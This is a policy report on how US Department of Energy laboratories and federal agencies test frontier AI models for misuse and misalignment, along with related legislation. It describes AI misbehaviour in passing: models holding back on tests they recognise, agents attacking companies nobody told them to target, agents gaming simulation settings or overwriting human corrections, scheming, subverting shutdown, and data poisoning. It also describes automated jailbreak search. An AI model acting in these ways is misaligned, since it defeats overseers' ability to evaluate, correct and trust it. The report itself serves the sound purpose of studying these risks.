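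TRAINS does not seem to have published a benchmark or a test result under its own name, so it is much harder to say what it has produced. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on unreleased models. NIST adds only that evaluators from other agencies "may participate", so the laboratories could have worked on most of the 40 or on very few.

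New agreements announced in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release and do related research. Developers often give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, because testers can't learn what a model knows if it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* emphasized. This could bring CAISI closer to the laboratories, since its original assignment was narrower. The House Science Committee (2026) lists "unclassified evaluations" among the duties that Lutnick gave CAISI, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. Nuclear weapons are not among them, presumably because NNSA already tested for them.

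The Trump administration's policy documents give DOE a supporting role at most. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has a section on keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. According to a guide to the plan from the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, CAISI leads this work with agencies that have relevant expertise. DOE clearly has that expertise on nuclear risks. The plan gives DOE a more specific task on foreign AI. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists DOE, CAISI and the National Security Council as the bodies that would assess the security implications of foreign frontier AI projects.

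DOE has no named role in the next major step, a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create the test. Developers may volunteer their strongest models for government review for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order mentions coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include DOE, but the NSA's director decides which models are strong enough for this review.

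Outsiders can't check how well this works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who took part. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. Most DOE laboratories are centers of this type, but none is among her four examples (at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon), which she chose because they already work with the agencies that run the tests.

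The government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026, after Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October that three senior CAISI officials will work under Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If the move goes ahead, Kratsios will have a leading role in both the Genesis Mission and the government's model testing. This could make it easier to connect the two, though the report doesn't mention a plan to do so or what will happen to TRAINS.

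### NNSA's nuclear tests and Anthropic's classifier

The best-documented tests for nuclear capabilities are those on Claude. NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Its later account of the project gives no results from the red teaming itself, so the public does not know how much Claude knew. The omission is understandable, because a list of the questions that a model answered well would help people who want to misuse it.

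After a year of testing, the two organizations built something that they could describe openly. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. They developed it in four steps:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with the company.
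2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic generated several hundred artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples, so that NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.
4. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

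On these figures, all the errors must have been worrying prompts that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the worrying prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 percent of the whole set, so about 73 percent of the test prompts were worrying (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which would mean only about 80 harmless prompts. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of 80.

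Real conversations have the opposite mix, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, and one such conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt at misuse. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 95 of the 100 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be genuine. (The rates are invented, because Anthropic has not published the real ones.)

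When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic during a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier mistakenly flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running and so hadn't written their prompts to fit it. That is better evidence than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic didn't report how many of the red team's prompts the classifier caught or missed.

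NNSA's contribution was valuable because no company could have written the list of signs without it, but it also depended on good relations with one company, Anthropic. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, March 2026) reported that Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology and that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. It isn't publicly clear whether NNSA stopped testing Claude or, if it did, for how long.

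### The Los Alamos biology study

In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a joint study. The laboratory planned to test how well GPT-4o, a model that could handle images and speech, helped experts carry out safe laboratory tasks. It eventually ran the study with novices instead, using o1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied "uplift", the improvement in a person's abilities that comes from the AI. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone.

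Each participant had about three days to insert a gene into harmless *E. coli* bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The researchers chose this task as a safe stand-in for techniques that a malicious person might need. Participants worked separately, under observation, and could try twice. The researchers checked the results with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass.

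| Stage | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole task, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Whole task, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The last row contains a discrepancy. The paper gives the internet group's total as three successes, but it describes only one more success on the second attempt, which would make two of five.

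The AI group did better at every stage where that was possible, but ten people are too few to draw a conclusion. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded on the first attempt anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference between success rates of 20 and 60 percent would take roughly 25 people in each group, and detecting one between 60 and 80 percent would take about 80 in each.

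Two other features of the design make the results hard to interpret. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so some of the successes were partly due to the experts. The task was also too easy. People without AI could mostly complete it, so the study could have missed real uplift from AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the task harder by limiting time, leaving out reagents or mislabeling samples.

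Their observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, the version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like this one should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance, because people vary too much and outcomes are hard to measure. This makes sense for learning how an AI helps or misleads someone, but it is less convincing as a general rule. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how large the effect is, and researchers usually deal with variation between people by recruiting more of them.

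### Who pays, and is it part of the Genesis Mission?

Los Alamos National Laboratory funded its study, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which supports projects that the laboratory selects. OpenAI provided the models and technical advice. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the cost of their work. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and has its own budget.

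A fourth source is DOE's office for energy cybersecurity, which runs a program called AI-FORTS. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes STAISYS, one of the office's projects with Sandia, which tests AI systems in simulated versions of critical energy infrastructure. The project checks whether the systems are fit for use there, so it is closer to ordinary assurance than to testing for dangerous capabilities.

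The documents that created or funded the Genesis Mission do not include this work. Trump's order of November 2025 does not require DOE to test commercial models for dangerous capabilities, and the Los Alamos study was done before it. The two efforts mainly share people and methods. Hodas works on both, and ModCon has its own red-teaming tools for scientific models. In October 2026, DOE released a Genesis package with guidance on AI safety and evaluating agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

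The Platform gives researchers access to frontier models, so the results of dangerous-capability tests could help DOE decide which models to offer and with what restrictions. DOE does not appear to have said publicly whether it uses the results this way.

### Misuse tests and misalignment tests

In a misuse test, evaluators act as a malicious user and try to get as much harmful help from the model as possible. In a misalignment test, they give the model ordinary work and watch whether it deceives them, exceeds its instructions or works toward a goal nobody gave it. The NNSA and Los Alamos projects both test for misuse. The DOE half of the 2024 memorandum also dealt with misuse, while the AI Safety Institute's half included whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". That is closer to misalignment, but it still concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to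 do.

The difference affects test design, starting with the choice of model version. CAISI often receives versions without safeguards, which are suitable for measuring the most that a malicious user could extract. But a model's tendencies depend partly on its safety training, so evaluators looking for misalignment need the version that the public or the laboratories will use.

Testing for misuse and testing whether agents exceed their authority also require different numbers of trials. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, a malicious user who asks 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting it, so misuse testers treat the model as capable. If an agent exceeds its authority once in 10,000 runs, laboratories that ran it 100,000 times could expect about ten cases, even though nobody is trying to cause them. Evaluators would need about 30,000 realistic runs to have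 a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case in testing.

The protections also differ. Anthropic's classifier would flag a conversation about weapons, but not an agent that quietly changed a simulation's settings to get a better score. Refusing harmful requests doesn't help either, because the scientist's request is legitimate and the agent takes the harmful step on its own.

Supporters of the present approach could reply that the laboratories should do the work only they can do. Nobody outside the government can judge answers about weapon design, whereas companies and nonprofit groups can study deception without classified data. Anthropic, for instance, assesses in its risk reports whether deception could undermine its evaluations. This is a good argument for having NNSA's specialists work on nuclear questions first.

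Misuse tests, however, assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. If a model answers a dangerous question correctly, evaluators know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have recognized the test and held back. VentureBeat, comparing how Anthropic and OpenAI test their models, describes attempts to game a test as the core problem with models that recognize one. How far a reassuring result from NNSA can be trusted therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the model was trying.

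Recent events also suggest that capability tests alone are not enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The framework measures how well a model can hack, but the more important question in those incidents was why the agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack.

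CAISI's newest public test is also mainly about misuse, and CAISI developed it with the company Scale AI, not a DOE laboratory. The test, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and that the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. The models often answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use, and they did not become more cautious as the risk rose relative to the benefit. These results cover how models judge users' requests as well as what they know, but not whether they pursue aims of their own.

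CNAS (2026), a Washington defense think tank, distinguishes an attacker's compromise of an AI system from misalignment, and it expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. It attributes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic partly to different views on how to handle these problems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that DOE's laboratories help set hazard levels that cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

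The laboratories could start without a new program by recording more in the tests they already run. In a hacking test, evaluators usually give an agent one target and record whether it gets in. They could also count how often the agent touches a computer outside the exercise, and record whether its final report mentions doing so. STAISYS may be a good place to try this, because an AI system can make mistakes on a simulated power grid without causing real outages.

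## Do laboratory scientists study interpretability and misalignment?

Besides carrying out DOE's programs, the laboratories run their own AI centers, and their scientists choose some of their own subjects. In 2025 and 2026 these scientists published useful work on attacks against AI models and on how to check what AI agents produce. Work on misalignment is much harder to find. The nearest examples are two essays by a Los Alamos computer scientist, mainly about how much authority an AI system should have.

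### Money that laboratories can direct themselves

Through the Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, Congress lets each laboratory spend a limited share of its budget on research that its own staff propose. The program paid for the Los Alamos biology study with OpenAI. The cap is 6 percent for most laboratories and 7 percent for the three weapons laboratories, and the money comes from a charge on the laboratory's other projects. Scientists submit ideas, colleagues review them, and managers choose projects, which usually last up to three years. DOE has to agree to the projects but doesn't set the topics.

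The ten Office of Science laboratories have a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion, so the 6 percent cap would let them direct almost $590 million a year themselves. That is twice the size of the Genesis competition, although the laboratories generally spend less than the cap and the money has to cover every field from particle physics to biology. A team of five working on misalignment might cost $2.5 million a year, at $500,000 per person including overheads. A laboratory with a $1 billion budget could pay for that team with about 4 percent of the money it is allowed to direct itself.

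So a laboratory doesn't have to wait for DOE to write a topic on misalignment. But managers often use this money to build skills that a DOE program will later pay for, and no DOE program pays for misalignment research, so they have less incentive to fund it.

### The laboratories' own centers

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) has the clearest assurance purpose. The laboratory set it up to deal with threats from AI that were "already present", according to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research*. The laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists four areas of current work: security assessments of whole AI systems, testing on supercomputers, research on vulnerabilities, and AI for very small devices. The assessments also cover the systems' hardware, data suppliers and the people who operate them. Amir Sadovnik,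 the center's research lead, runs projects on AI risk, hostile attacks and the weaknesses of language models, according to his laboratory profile, *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*. Oak Ridge doesn't give a staff count or budget for the center on these pages.

CAISER's main new tool is Photon, which searches for ways to break a model. Its developers adapted it from DeepHyper, software that Oak Ridge had used for training large neural networks. Photon starts with attacks from the published literature, tries variations, and continues until it stops finding new weaknesses. Many independent programs run at once on the Frontier supercomputer and share what they learn. Jamison (2026), in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*, reports a rate of about 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

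At that rate Photon can find rare failures. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds against a model, Photon would have about a 45 percent chance of finding a failure within an hour and a 95 percent chance within five hours. A person typing 20 prompts an hour would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years, to make as many attempts as Photon makes in five hours. These probabilities treat the attempts as independent, but Photon learns from each one. Jamison gives Photon's speed but not the number of weaknesses it has found.

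CAISER's other tool, Lantern, lets researchers try attacks interactively. Edmon Begoli, the center's director, said it would help them understand threats to critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Both tools look for inputs that make a model fail, so they might miss an agent that pursues the wrong goal during ordinary work.

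*Center for AI @PNNL* lists the core activities of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's (PNNL) AI center as advancing AI, training and hiring staff, supporting AI projects across the laboratory, and managing partnerships. Evaluation and interpretability aren't on the list, though supporting projects includes "project governance". PNNL's work on what it calls "assured autonomy" appears to be separate. Scott Godwin, who directs PNNL's Center for Continuum Computing, said in January 2026 that the laboratory was investing in reliable and safe autonomous systems and setting up a team of specialists in autonomous experiments, which he called the "pit crew". In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a ‘Storming Phase’ Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), he described the problem as how to "move fast without compromising trust". PNNL has more than 500 separate computing environments close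 to its instruments, each with its own staff and rules, so a common method of assurance would be useful but hard to introduce. Godwin didn't give the team's size or describe any results.

At the other four laboratories, the known work is spread over individual projects.

| Laboratory | Center or project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | CAISER, with Photon and Lantern | Find and fix weaknesses in AI systems |
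| PNNL | Center for AI; assured autonomy | Advance and support AI; make autonomous experiments reliable |
| Livermore | AI Assurance Testbed | Test models for use in the energy sector |
| Sandia | STAISYS | Test AI systems on simulated infrastructure |
| Los Alamos | ArtIMis and its URSA agents | Develop AI for the laboratory's missions, with attention to uncertainty and trust |
| Argonne | AISAC and several research papers | Give scientists AI agents whose work people can audit |

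### Attacks on models that scientists use

Developers usually test language models for general failings such as false answers to common questions, offensive content or help with obvious crimes. In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) of Argonne asked whether these tests suit models used for science. They reviewed the literature and sorted the threats into eight kinds, four that arise while people use a model and four that arise during its training.

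The Argonne team found almost no tests for several threats that matter in science. For example, an attacker could submit a malformed protein file that makes an agent use up time on a shared supercomputer, and no benchmark measures how well agents resist this. Data poisoning is a greater worry because ordinary tests may miss it. The team cites a medical study in which researchers replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training data with misinformation. The model gave harmful advice but still passed standard medical exams.

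The team also showed that prompts written for chemistry, biology and infrastructure could lead three commercial models to make dangerous suggestions. The team selected these examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. One of the three models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2022. The team proposes a defense only as a concept and doesn't report how well it works.

Chaturvedi and colleagues define safety as preventing unintended physical or biological harm. This includes harm from an agent that chooses explosive reaction conditions by mistake. But most of the threats they list involve attackers, and the RFA's cybersecurity topic also focuses on attackers, so the agent's own mistakes get less attention than the definition suggests.

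### Agents that run accelerators and simulations

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for experiments. Researchers there connected a language-model agent to its control system and had the agent carry out a physics experiment with several stages. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) reports that the agent could turn a request in ordinary English into a safe procedure on the working machine, and that preparation took about a hundredth of the time an expert would need to write the scripts.

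The agent writes a plan before it acts, can use only a limited set of tools, and leaves scripts and records that people can inspect. The researchers say that it kept to the safety limits that human operators follow. This is good evidence that the limits work, but weaker evidence about how the agent behaves. If the control system blocks forbidden settings, the machine stays safe however often the agent tries them. Counting the blocked commands would show how often it tried, and a control system can log them with almost no extra work.

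Other accelerators are also adopting agents. *Advances In AI for Science*, a March 2026 slide deck from the Department of Energy (DOE), reports that Osprey, an agent for accelerator operators, is running at eight facilities. DOE plans to move from AI assistance to fully autonomous operation, including automatic recovery from faults.

Livermore researchers have built a group of agents that design fuel capsules for fusion experiments. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes how the agents run a batch of detailed simulations, train an emulator (also called a surrogate model) on the results, study the emulator's images, and propose a better capsule. All of this takes place in simulation, and the researchers suggest later using experimental data to correct the models.

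Such a loop can overrate its own designs. Suppose 1,000 designs would all really produce 10 units of energy, and the emulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The design with the best prediction will appear to produce about 13.2 units, because searching for the highest prediction also finds the largest error. A detailed simulation of the winning design would expose this mistake, though not a bug in the simulation code itself. (The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever someone picks the best of many uncertain predictions.)

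Agents also write simulation codes. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) discusses their work on TMAP8, an Idaho National Laboratory code that tracks tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, through materials. The typical error was code that ran and looked plausible but was wrong. In one case, the simulation model lacked a term for the tritium that escapes when heat repairs defects in a material, so it overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped.

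Agents that work from a published description tend to copy its mistakes, so their work would pass a test against that description. Catching the errors requires validation against measurements. A file of rules on coding style, testing and saving changes made the errors less frequent but did not eliminate them.

### Checking what agents claim

Lawrence Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots make materials that computers have proposed, became a well-known warning about unchecked results. Its team reported dozens of new compounds in 2023. Other scientists then argued that many were slightly different forms of known materials and that the automated analysis was worse than a human expert's. One compound had also been in the training data. The team later issued a correction saying the compounds were new to the prediction platform but not to science.

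*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) concludes from cases like this that verifying discoveries has become harder than proposing them. Oak Ridge published the report in July, with 28 contributors from several institutions. The DOE computing program that sponsors the RFA's trust topics also funded the report, through a project on a testbed for agents in science. A year earlier, the group had set 14 milestones for connecting automated laboratories, and in the report it graded the field's progress on each. Progress was fastest where better AI models were enough, while tasks that needed verification, governance or cooperation between institutions mostly remained open.

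The group responded by making verification and safety two of its seven main subjects, with two new milestones for each. Like the Genesis working meeting on agents, it recommends giving an agent more freedom only as its record supports this. It adds that the limits should depend on the cost and reversibility of each action. Before a high-consequence action, someone should also check measurements that the agent doesn't control, because an agent can reason correctly from a false picture of the world. The roadmap is a plan supported by a literature survey, and its grades are the group's provisional judgments.

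Four Argonne scientists at the Advanced Photon Source, another X-ray facility, worked on a practical part of this problem. A log of every call to a language model can run to thousands of entries without recording which measurement supports which conclusion. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving each scientific claim its own record, as in this example:

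1. An agent writes a draft that claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points.
2. Software extracts the claim and links it to the row of the experiment log that the claim cites.
3. A checking program compares the two numbers.
4. If they differ, the program marks the claim "unsupported" and stores both values with the reason.
5. A reviewer can ask for every unsupported claim without reading the whole log.

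The Argonne design also keeps rejected candidates and failed replications, so an agent can't drop them from the record without leaving a trace. Like the Agent Run Record proposed for Genesis, it stores human interventions, and it links them to the actions that followed. Yin and colleagues want to expose failures such as a later autonomous step overwriting a person's correction. Although the paper is about record-keeping, this failure raises, on a small scale, the question of whether people can still correct an AI system.

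The proposal has no test results yet. The Argonne scientists acknowledge that the checkers may be wrong, and a claim can match its cited data even when the data are bad. To catch an agent that conceals its actions, auditors would need records written by the software around it, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out.

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos, one of the developers of URSA, considers what happens if machine reasoning becomes plentiful. He imagines agents that propose 10,000 compositions for a material. Simulations reduce them to 40 and a program chooses six to make, but there is instrument time for only two, so almost all the rejections rest on simulation alone. Scoring the candidates one at a time will not reveal a mistaken assumption that they all share. He recommends reserving some experiments for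 results that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the program.

DeBardeleben responds to the objection that better AI should also make checking easier. He accepts that agents could improve the analysis, but argues that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made. His argument is convincing for materials and fuel capsules, but it applies much less to mathematics, where a computer can often do the checking too. His essay includes no original experiments, and its premise of very capable AI is a thought experiment.

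### Two uses of interpretability

Scientists at the laboratories use interpretability, often to learn about nature from a model. DOE's March slides include an example from fuel cells, which need catalysts containing platinum. Researchers trained AI models on X-ray measurements of cheaper catalysts made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, along with data on each catalyst's activity. They hope to identify which features of the X-ray spectrum correlate with high activity, and use them to work out which sites in the material catalyze the reaction.

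In this kind of study, the model is only an intermediate step. If its predictions change sharply when researchers alter one part of the spectrum, they have a hypothesis about the catalyst, which they can test by making a sample with more of the suspected sites. If the sample is no more active, the hypothesis was wrong or incomplete. Researchers can get the right answer by experiment, even if it takes months.

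Misalignment researchers use interpretability to find out what a model is doing and, if possible, what its goals are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes the method as reverse-engineering the computations inside a model. Researchers can then change the model's internal signals to steer its behavior, or remove a pattern of deceptive reasoning and see whether the deception stops. This requires access to the model's weights and internal signals, so researchers cannot use the method on most commercial models.

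An experiment on deception shows how difficult the second use is. Suppose a model says it has thought of a number and later denies that the number was seven. It may have lied, or it may have made up an answer when asked, without ever having picked a number. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher rather than a laboratory scientist, tested such distinctions on two families of open-weight models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behavior that looked deceptive had no deceptive mechanism behind it. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer, which is direct evidence of such a mechanism. Shkolnikov adds that even this doesn't establish that the model is an agent in its own right.

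The two uses differ mainly in how the answer can be checked. A simple deception detector multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Its developers need examples of real deception to set the weights and measure the errors. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), another study from outside the laboratories, explains that these are scarce because a model instructed to deceive may only be playing a part. It also reports that larger, newer models found most of the scenarios in one standard test unconvincing. If a detector flagged only 20 of 100 scripted lies, it might have missed the other 80, or it might have been right not to flag them because the model was only acting.

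A physicist who uses AI to study catalysts would already know some of the methods of interpretability and misalignment research, since researchers in both fields alter parts of a system and measure the effect. But the physicist has no practice with a subject that may behave differently because it is being tested. Laboratory scientists who wanted to move from using AI to studying it would need new skills, mainly in designing tests in which a model behaves as it would in normal use.

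### How much work on misalignment is there?

Seven searches of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, found no paper on interpretability, deception, misalignment or jailbreaks posted since January 2025 that a laboratory scientist had clearly led. The searches paired these terms with the names of Livermore, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, or with the phrase "national laboratory". One paper on red teaming had a single Oak Ridge co-author.

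These searches could easily have missed relevant work. The archive's search doesn't sort papers by employer, and scientists may publish elsewhere or do classified work. The searches for Los Alamos and Argonne covered only papers on the reliability of agents. None of the searches covered calibration, though the laboratories have likely published on it, given their long experience with uncertainty quantification. Misalignment research at the laboratories is hard to find and probably small in scale.

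Two of the papers above touch on misalignment, but neither investigates how a misaligned goal might arise or how to detect one. The Oak Ridge roadmap briefly lists "misalignment of objectives and ethical norms" among the hazards of people working with agents. The Argonne paper on threats cites a test for deceptive reasoning but treats such reasoning as one of many attacks that someone could build into a model.

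DeBardeleben deals with the question most directly. The risk of losing a job or a reputation helps keep human operators from misusing their authority. An AI system faces no such risk, so when it misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organizations around it. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), he accepts that alignment can improve an agent's behavior but argues that it can't replace this missing accountability. Institutions should therefore rely on "structural trust", which begins with limits on what the system can change without review. In his later essay, he calls for an external way to stop an agent, as DOE's guide for Genesis teams does. He adds that it must work at machine speed, because a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks.

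Like the fail-safes in DOE's 2025 strategy, such limits protect a laboratory regardless of why an agent misbehaves. They also make it unnecessary to give machines a stake in their own future, which might not help because it could give them a reason to hide mistakes from the people who can retrain them.

Limiting an agent's authority works less well when the agent can do harm through permitted actions, as when a fusion-design agent picks the simulation settings that make its capsule look best. Claim records like Argonne's might not catch this either, because the reported yield would match the simulation log. Someone would have to rerun the design with settings the agent didn't choose, then find out why it chose the ones it did.

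## Has anyone proposed that DOE study loss of control?

Senators drafted bills in 2024 and 2025 that would have DOE study AI systems that deceive people or act against their intentions. Congress let the 2024 bill lapse and has taken no visible action on the 2025 bill since it was introduced. Neither the Genesis order nor the bill that would turn it into law gives DOE this task.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

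Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025, eight weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the program would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries".

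The bill covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in just under 12 days. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

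- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

"Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown.

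This definition of loss of control is much broader than the usual one, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Only the item on oversight and shutdown is close to the usual meaning. The item on unintended goals describes misalignment, and the first item would cover a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in French.

The breadth of the bill's definition could distort the program's data. Suppose that in 100,000 tasks, system A ignores a minor instruction 2,000 times and switches off a monitor once, while system B ignores an instruction 500 times and switches off the monitor 100 times. Under that definition, A has 2,001 loss-of-control events and B has 600, although most people would be far more worried about B. DOE would need a severity scale, which the bill does not require.

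One part of the definitions would improve on current practice by counting failed attempts as incidents. DOE would therefore have to count the times an agent tried a forbidden command and the software blocked it.

### What the bill requires of developers and of DOE

Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, give DOE a system's code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could release a covered system commercially without meeting these duties. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

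Critics and supporters disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". The bill has no approval step, so a developer could hand over everything DOE wanted, do badly on every test, and still release its system. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledges that DOE would have no power to regulate, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. This view has some basis, because the bill doesn't define what counts as taking part in the program, and a Secretary could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material.

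Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and update it every year. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

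The bill gives DOE much less guidance on the testing itself. For jailbreaking, it requires red teams to match or exceed the techniques they expect attackers to use. For scheming and loss of control, it calls for data on how likely they are but leaves DOE to work out how to measure that. It also calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible but doesn't define "blind". The word could mean that the model can't tell it is being tested, in which case the provision would address one of the hardest problems in misalignment research, or only that the assessors don't know whose model they are testing.

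Supporters mainly value the evidence the program would produce. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes DOE's task as generating data to guide federal oversight. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, welcomes the focus on superintelligence. It objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally, and that the plan for Congress need not cover development in other countries.

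The first objection is largely right, though the text gives DOE more power than the objection implies. Anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run counts as a developer, so DOE could probably request information at that stage. But the developer wouldn't have to tell DOE that training had begun, and DOE can't ask about a system it hasn't heard of. The ban applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it wouldn't cover a case like the one in July 2026, when AI agents attacked an outside company during a test.

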